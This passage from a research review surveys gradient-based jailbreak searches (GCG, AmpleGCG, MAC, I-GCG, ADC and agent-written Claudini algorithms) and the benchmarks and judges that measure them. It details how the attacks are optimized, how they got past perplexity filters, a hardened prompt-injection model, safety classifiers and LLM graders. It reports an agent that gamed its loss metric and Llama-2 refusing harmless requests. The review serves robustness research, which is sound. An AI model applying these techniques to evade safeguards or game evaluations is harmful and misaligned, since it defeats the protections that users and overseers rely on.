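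That 99% depends on many attempts, because on average only 11 of the 200 suffixes worked. Trying many suffixes also helps plain GCG. A single universal suffix succeeded on 39% of the same requests, while 257 suffixes saved from the same six-hour run together succeeded on 94%. GCG succeeded on only 1% when it ran a separate search for each request, but that comparison favored AmpleGCG because Liao and Sun had chosen 56 of the 100 requests from those on which such searches had already failed.

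The four seconds also exclude the time needed to generate the training data. Liao and Sun report that GCG takes 122 hours per 100 requests on Llama-2. At that rate, searching all 445 requests would take more than 500 hours. AmpleGCG is much more useful to someone who wants to attack many requests, such as a developer testing a model, than to someone with one request.

A version of AmpleGCG trained on suffixes from four Vicuna and Guanaco models also worked on GPT-3.5. With 200 suffixes, it jailbroke the early 2024 model on 92% of requests. It succeeded on only 6% of requests to GPT-4, and on 12% with twice as many suffixes. AmpleGCG's suffixes are still gibberish, but Liao and Sun got past a perplexity filter on 80% of requests by repeating the request, which lowered the prompt's average perplexity. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter, which checks each part of the prompt separately, would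 probably still catch the suffixes.

### Speeding up the search

GCG spends most of its time running the target model on 512 candidates at every step. In Probe Sampling, the method of Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, a much smaller model, GPT-2, screens the candidates first. GPT-2 calculates a loss for all of them while the target model does so for a small random sample. The method then compares how the two models rank that sample. If α is their agreement, from 0 to 1, the number of candidates that go on to the target model is

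(1 − α) · 512 / R

where R is a fixed reduction factor. With R at 8 and α at 0.5, only 32 candidates remain. The method measures agreement anew at each step because GPT-2 is a better guide for some suffixes than for others.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Probe Sampling cut the time per step from 9.2 seconds to 2.6 and raised the share of requests jailbroken from 69% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that imperfect screening adds useful randomness to a search that otherwise gets stuck. Their main reported speedup, 5.6 times, comes from combining Probe Sampling with simulated annealing, an old technique that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to keep exploring. Annealing alone made GCG 3.4 times faster.

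Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, changed how GCG uses the gradient. Their method, Momentum Accelerated GCG (MAC), carries information over from earlier steps. If gₜ is the newest gradient, MAC draws up its shortlist from a running average,

g ← μg + (1 − μ)gₜ

where a larger μ gives more weight to the past. With μ at zero, this is ordinary GCG. The average should help most with universal suffixes, because successive gradients come from different requests and can pull in different directions.

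The results weakly support that explanation. In 20-step runs on Vicuna with μ at 0.6, the average ASR of universal suffixes across requests rose from 38.1% to 48.6%, while the ASR of suffixes tailored to single requests rose only from 75% to 76%. The larger gain is uncertain because MAC's five runs had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. On Mistral, the improvement was only about three points.

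Bigger gains came from changing GCG's target and starting point. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) combined three changes in a method called I-GCG. They extended the target opening with a statement that the reply is harmful, because models sometimes produced the usual opening and then refused. They started each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. They also let the search change several tokens at once, by merging the seven best single-token changes one after another and keeping the merged version with the lowest loss.

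| Version tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Share of 50 requests jailbroken (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54 | 510 |
| New target only | 82 | 955 |
| Several tokens at once only | 72 | 418 |
| Better starting point only | 68 | 64 |
| All three | 100 | 55 |

The new target raised the success rate most but slowed the search, while the starting suffix accounted for most of the speedup. Finding that suffix still requires a separate search. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) points out that step counts also omit some of the computation, because merging candidates requires extra loss calculations. It proposes using the gradient to pick several positions and changing them together, without first testing each change separately.

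Jia and colleagues' comparison with other attacks shows that success rates carry over poorly between papers. On Llama-2, they measured 26% for Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, compared with 61% in the original paper, and 28% for AmpleGCG, compared with 99%. Liao and Sun had reported 40% for AutoDAN. Jia and colleagues checked successes by hand, which would lower their figures, and AmpleGCG's rate depends on how many suffixes are tried. Liu and colleagues had also tested Llama-2 without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and they acknowledge that their search performs poorly when that prompt is robust.

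Adaptive Dense-to-Sparse Constrained Optimization (ADC) replaces GCG's token swaps altogether. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, let each position in the suffix hold a weighted blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, which ordinary gradient methods can adjust smoothly. Earlier attacks had tried this too, but replacing each finished blend with its nearest real token usually ruined the result. ADC narrows the blends gradually instead. After each step it keeps only the S largest weights at each position, where

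S = e^(number of target tokens the model still predicts wrongly)

When the model gets ten tokens of the target wrong, each position can blend about 22,000 tokens, which is hardly a limit. With three wrong, each position can blend about 20, and with none wrong, it holds a single token. So the search has the most freedom when it is furthest from succeeding, and because the blends narrow as it improves, little is lost in the final conversion to text.

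Hu and colleagues, who include GCG co-author Matt Fredrikson, report that their method beat GCG on Llama-2, Vicuna and Zephyr with two-thirds of the computation and half the running time. It also succeeded on 26.5% of requests to R2D2, the model adversarially trained on GCG, where earlier attacks of this type had almost never succeeded. So R2D2's resistance was partly specific to GCG's search method and did not extend to every other attack that optimizes gibberish suffixes.

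Nearly all these methods placed the adversarial tokens after the request. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran GCG with the tokens in front instead. These prefixes jailbroke Qwen2.5-7B on 60% of requests, compared with 45% for suffixes, but did worse on Mistral, at 71% compared with 94%. They then tried each string in both positions and counted a request as jailbroken if either worked. This raised the success rate from 83% to 99% for strings optimized as prefixes on Vicuna, and from 24% to 73% for strings optimized as suffixes on Llama-2 and transferred to Vicuna. Some of this gain may come from having a second attempt.

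### Comparing the attacks at equal compute

These papers use different requests, judges and computing budgets, so we cannot tell from their success rates which search is best. *Claudini* (March 2026, later revised) compares 33 methods with the same computing budget and tests whether AI agents can write better ones.

The researchers removed anything specific to jailbreaking so that they could measure only the quality of the search. Each method had to find 15 tokens that would make a model output a random sequence of ten tokens. They scored the methods by their loss on sequences not used to develop the methods. They also tuned many of the methods on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, using Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically.

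| Method | Average loss over five models, default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| I-GCG with LSGM (the strongest earlier method) | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| Jia and colleagues' multi-token search | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe Sampling | 4.10 | not tuned |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| Best algorithms by Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.85 | – |

The I-GCG in the top row comes from a different team than Jia and colleagues' method of the same name. LSGM, an add-on to the top-row method, rescales gradients inside the model.

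Most of the improvements on GCG look modest in this test. Tuning GCG's own settings lowered its loss to 3.26, below the untuned results of MAC, Probe Sampling and the multi-token search. Comparisons with GCG's default settings may therefore attribute to a new idea gains that tuning alone could provide. However, the test omits some real advantages. Because it uses random targets, it can't measure the benefit of Jia and colleagues' better target openings, which contributed most to their success rate.

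In the second part of the study, Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a loop without human help. It read the code and results of the earlier methods, wrote a new algorithm, tested it and used the result to plan the next one. Over 100 experiments, it worked on three models in turn. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest earlier method had a test loss of 4.02, which tuning reduced to 2.45. Claude's best algorithm reached 0.26, and one by another AI model, Kimi K2.6, reached 0.24. Judging by their size, these losses appear to be averages per token. If so, the typical probability that Qwen gave each target token was about 2% at a loss of 4.02, 9% at 2.45 and 77% at 0.26.

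The advantage did not extend to Llama-2-7B, where the same Claude algorithm had a loss of 4.49, compared with 4.15 for plain GCG. Tuned GCG had the lowest loss on that model, at 3.05.

Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known ideas. Claude's best algorithm merges ADC with LSGM, and 46 of its versions differed only in their settings. The more original additions were ways to escape when a search stalls, such as randomly replacing some tokens after a period without improvement. Claude did much worse with less access to earlier work. When it was given only GCG instead of the full library, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12 rather than 0.12, even though it could search the internet.

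The agents also looked for shortcuts. The suffix was longer than the target, so GPT-5.5 could start the search with the target already in the input. This lowered the loss without improving the algorithm, and the researchers excluded it from the main comparison.

The new algorithms also worked in a realistic prompt injection test on the hardened model Meta-SecAlign-70B. The researchers hid an instruction to output one fixed word and tried it alongside 50 harmless user requests. The best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded on 82% of the requests, and the best algorithms from Claude and Kimi succeeded on all 50. The agents had developed these algorithms on other models using random targets. In a separate test, algorithms written by Claude also got past an open-weight safety classifier more often than any earlier method.

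*Claudini* argues that developers should treat attacks of this kind as the minimum test for a new defense, and that its results are a lower bound on what research agents can do. The agents could judge an idea only by running a complete attack, while a human researcher would also examine partial results. Their algorithms are still white-box attacks, like the earlier methods they built on.

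## How is robustness measured, and is GCG still a good test?

An attack's measured success rate depends on both the attack and how replies are judged. Early papers often counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". This rule takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but it can't distinguish a harmful answer from nonsense. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested the rule on 200 jailbreak attempts that three experts had labeled and 100 harmless exchanges. The rule was right 56% of the time and counted 64% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks.

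Papers also differed in which requests they used and how much of each reply they examined. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine evaluation setups in earlier work. One used 40 behaviors and judged the replies by hand, while another used 390 and had a language model judge them. Earlier papers also had no standard length for the generated replies. With phrase matching, the length alone could change the ASR by up to 30%, probably because a longer reply leaves more room for a refusal phrase.

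### HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in February 2024 to replace these setups with a common one. It has 510 harmful behaviors in four functional categories:

- 200 standard behaviors, which are self-contained requests like those in AdvBench
- 100 copyright behaviors, which ask for protected text such as song lyrics
- 100 contextual behaviors, which come with background material, such as a voter's personal details and a request for a misleading email tailored to that person
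- 110 multimodal behaviors, which come with an image

The contextual behaviors are meant to capture help that a search engine can't give. In a small test, one of the researchers found answers on Google for 10 of 20 AdvBench behaviors but for none of 20 contextual ones. The team also removed or changed requests that many people would make for legitimate reasons.

Developers can tune an attack or defense on 100 validation behaviors but must keep the other 410 for the final test. During evaluation, the attack generates test cases for each behavior, the target model answers each one in up to 512 tokens, and a judge labels the replies. The model always picks its most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same reply. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases that elicit the behavior.

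The judge is a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. Its verdicts matched human labels 93% of the time, compared with 88% for a GPT-4 judge from the PAIR paper and 70% for a search for refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues also tested it on replies that a judge might misclassify: refusals followed by compliance, unrelated harmless text, and harmful text that answered a different request. Its accuracy was at least 93% on each set, compared with 28% to 45% for the refusal-phrase search. For copyright behaviors, a separate program uses hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, to check whether the reply reproduces the protected text.

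An attack that uses the judge during its search could exploit the judge's mistakes. HarmBench therefore forbids optimizing against the final judge and provides a second, slightly less accurate one for development.

A reply counts as a successful attack if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote has errors. Otherwise, a model could look safe just because it was incompetent.

Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did poorly against at least one attack. Within six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Robustness differed a lot between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size. Copyright was an exception, because the largest models reproduced more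 protected text. The researchers suspect that smaller models can't recite it.

### JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT

JailbreakBench, released in April 2024, is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviors. It pairs each one with a harmless request on the same topic to detect models that refuse too much. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests even with no added defense, so part of its apparent robustness may be excessive caution. But some of these requests are borderline, and developers might disagree about whether a model should answer them.

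The benchmark also publishes the prompts, replies and verdicts behind its results, so other researchers can check an attack without repeating the search. It does not standardize the attacks, because Chao and colleagues want attackers to adapt to each defense. Its judge, Llama 3 70B, agreed with the human labels 91% of the time. HarmBench's judge agreed with them 78% of the time on the same examples, mainly because it flagged many of the harmless exchanges.

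Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, were concerned with attacks that stop a model from refusing but yield nothing useful. When they tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts with answers that a person can check. A language model scores each reply as

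score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A vague reply therefore scores close to zero even if the model did not refuse.

Human raters scored 1,361 replies from 0 to 1. Refusal matching overestimated these scores by an average of 0.48, while StrongREJECT and HarmBench's judge were each off by about 0.01. Refusal matching also tended to rank jailbreak methods in the opposite order from the raters (correlation −0.39). Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable. The attacks that most reliably prevent a refusal may therefore produce some of the worst answers.

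HarmBench measures whether the model tried to comply, which makes it a better test of safety training. StrongREJECT measures how much the reply would help an attacker, which is closer to measuring harm.

### How reliable are the judges?

Two studies from 2026 disagree sharply about these judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels for replies that four open models gave to HarmBench requests under several attacks, including GCG. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judges, including HarmBench's, did only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

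The labels cover only replies that a version of StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on 1,437 of them. The paper gives the same counts but attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. This selection leaves out the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right, so the result measures accuracy on hard cases rather than overall accuracy.

Hard cases matter most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, and a single false alarm among them counts as a success. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

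Judges performed much better in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026). On 400 labeled replies, some of them from GCG attacks, StrongREJECT was right 90% of the time and HarmBench's judge 88%. On 330 replies from a second dataset, which excluded refusals, StrongREJECT reached 93%. JailbreakBench's judge did worse, and only 65% of the replies it flagged in the second dataset were real jailbreaks, but Mu ran its instructions on a Qwen model rather than the original Llama. Leaving out refusals can't fully explain the other study's near-chance result, because StrongREJECT did well without them here. That study chose replies that one judge had already flagged, which probably made its sample much harder to judge.

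The choice of judge can also change which attack looks best. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests and scored the responses with three judges. For five of the attacks, the table shows the share of requests jailbroken, averaged over Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3.

| Attack | Refusal phrases (%) | Fine-tuned classifier (%) | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions (%) |
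|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasive rewriting (PAP) | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

GCG beats AutoDAN under the first two judges and loses to it under the third. Translation falls from first place to last. In 31 of 50 Vicuna replies that Nguyen and colleagues checked, the model had only translated the request back into English. The last column isn't neutral either, because PAIR and PAP built their attacks with the same Qwen3 model that serves as the judge. Nobody had validated that model as a judge in this setting.

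The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without an attack. Every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, and the Qwen3 judge counted half the requests as jailbroken. The figure was 42% in a rough check by hand. They recommend giving plain requests as many attempts as the attack gets, since some of an attack's apparent success may come from repetition.

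### GCG as a baseline

GCG became a standard point of comparison within months. Five of the nine other papers in Mazeika and colleagues' survey of evaluation setups compare their methods with GCG: those on PAIR, TAP, PAP, GPTFUZZER and Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN. HarmBench and JailbreakBench both include GCG among their attacks. HarmBench has remained in use, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) lists it among five benchmarks that appear in this literature.

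Researchers have also applied GCG to problems other than jailbreaks, because its search needs only a target output and a model's gradients. They have used it for ordinary prompt injection and adapted it to systems that retrieve documents before answering. Results on other targets have been mixed.

One such target is a language model that grades text. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for short phrases that raise the score of any text containing them. Phrases they found on a small open model also made Llama-2, Mistral and ChatGPT give top marks regardless of the text. GCG worked less well than a simpler search that adds the best available word at each step. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks on models that grade translations, code and other work. GCG and similar white-box searches transferred poorly and,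 once scores were adjusted for changes in quality, lowered the average score instead of raising it. A fixed template that combined several simple tricks raised the score in 95% of translation tests.

These graders mostly assess quality rather than harm, but automated jailbreak judges are often language models too. An attacker who can influence the text a judge evaluates may be able to change its verdict.

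GCG has also been tried on diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens of a reply in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, tested it on one called LLaDA, using 50 requests that LLaDA had not answered harmfully. Suffixes mostly failed and often produced nonsense, while changing a few tokens of the request itself worked better. A lower loss did not reliably mean a better attack. Estimating the loss also took a lot of compute, since 128 runs of the model are recommended for each candidate. Neyroud and Corley had enough compute for only 60 steps with 32 candidates each, so their result is weak evidence of how robust diffusion models are.

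### What a GCG score can show

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Tan, Li and colleagues tested GCG on three newer models, using AdvBench and a set of coding requests written by GPT-4o. Each figure is an attack success rate (ASR) averaged over ten runs.

| Requests and judge | Qwen2.5-0.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) | GPT-OSS-20B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, refusal phrases | 93.3 | 68.7 | – |
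| AdvBench, GPT-4o | 62.6 | 39.9 | 4.0 |
| Coding, refusal phrases | 92.7 | 80.6 | – |
| Coding, GPT-4o | 66.1 | 63.4 | 12.3 |

Refusal matching again gave much higher attack success rates (ASR) than a language model judge. It was unusable on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, because that model's written reasoning rarely contains the usual refusal phrases. Tan and colleagues also tested a version of GCG with more randomness in its search. It raised the ASR on Llama from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured by refusal matching, but made little difference when GPT-4o judged the responses.

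Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, but their three models also come from different developers and were trained differently. Mazeika and colleagues found no such trend when they compared models of different sizes within the same family. Tan and colleagues also used only 200 steps with 100 candidates each, less than a tenth of the original search, which may have been too little for the largest model.

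Llama and GPT-OSS were clearly easier to jailbreak with the coding requests, but Qwen was hardly any easier. Tan and colleagues suggest that harmful intent is harder for a model to recognize in code. One of their examples, a script to delete a server's audit logs, could have an innocent purpose, so some of the difference may come from how clearly harmful the requests are.

The main objection to using GCG as a test is that its default version is weak. In Chao and colleagues' tests, it jailbroke Llama-2 on 3% of behaviors, while an attack that combined a hand-written template with random changes to a suffix succeeded on 90% without using gradients. Comparing a new attack only with default GCG can therefore exaggerate the new attack's advantage, as *Claudini*'s tuned comparisons suggested.

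GCG can also make a narrow defense look strong. Chao and colleagues added defenses to Vicuna-13B and reused the prompts that had worked without them:

| Attack | No defense (%) | Perplexity filter (%) | SmoothLLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80 | 3 | 4 |
| PAIR | 69 | 69 | 55 |
| Hand-written template | 90 | 90 | 73 |
| Template with random search | 89 | 88 | 68 |

Someone who tested only GCG would conclude that both defenses had nearly solved the problem. These prompts were also not adapted to the defenses, so a determined attacker would probably do better. R2D2, the model trained on GCG attacks, had the same weakness.

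GCG still has practical advantages. Its code is public, and it needs neither human attackers nor a second language model, which a provider might change or withdraw. The standard version also doesn't use a judge during its search, so the search can't favor prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a variant that uses a judge's verdicts produced replies that were harder to assess. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge scored 0.64 at separating harmful replies from harmless ones for standard GCG and 0.48 for the variant, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

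Public code does not guarantee identical results, because the search is random. Srivastava and colleagues advise repeating a test several times, since the success rate may change from one session to the next. Publishing the suffixes, as JailbreakBench does, still lets others check the replies and apply a different judge.

A high success rate for GCG is good evidence that a model or defense is weak, if the judge is reliable. A low rate is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the search may have failed to find an attack that exists.
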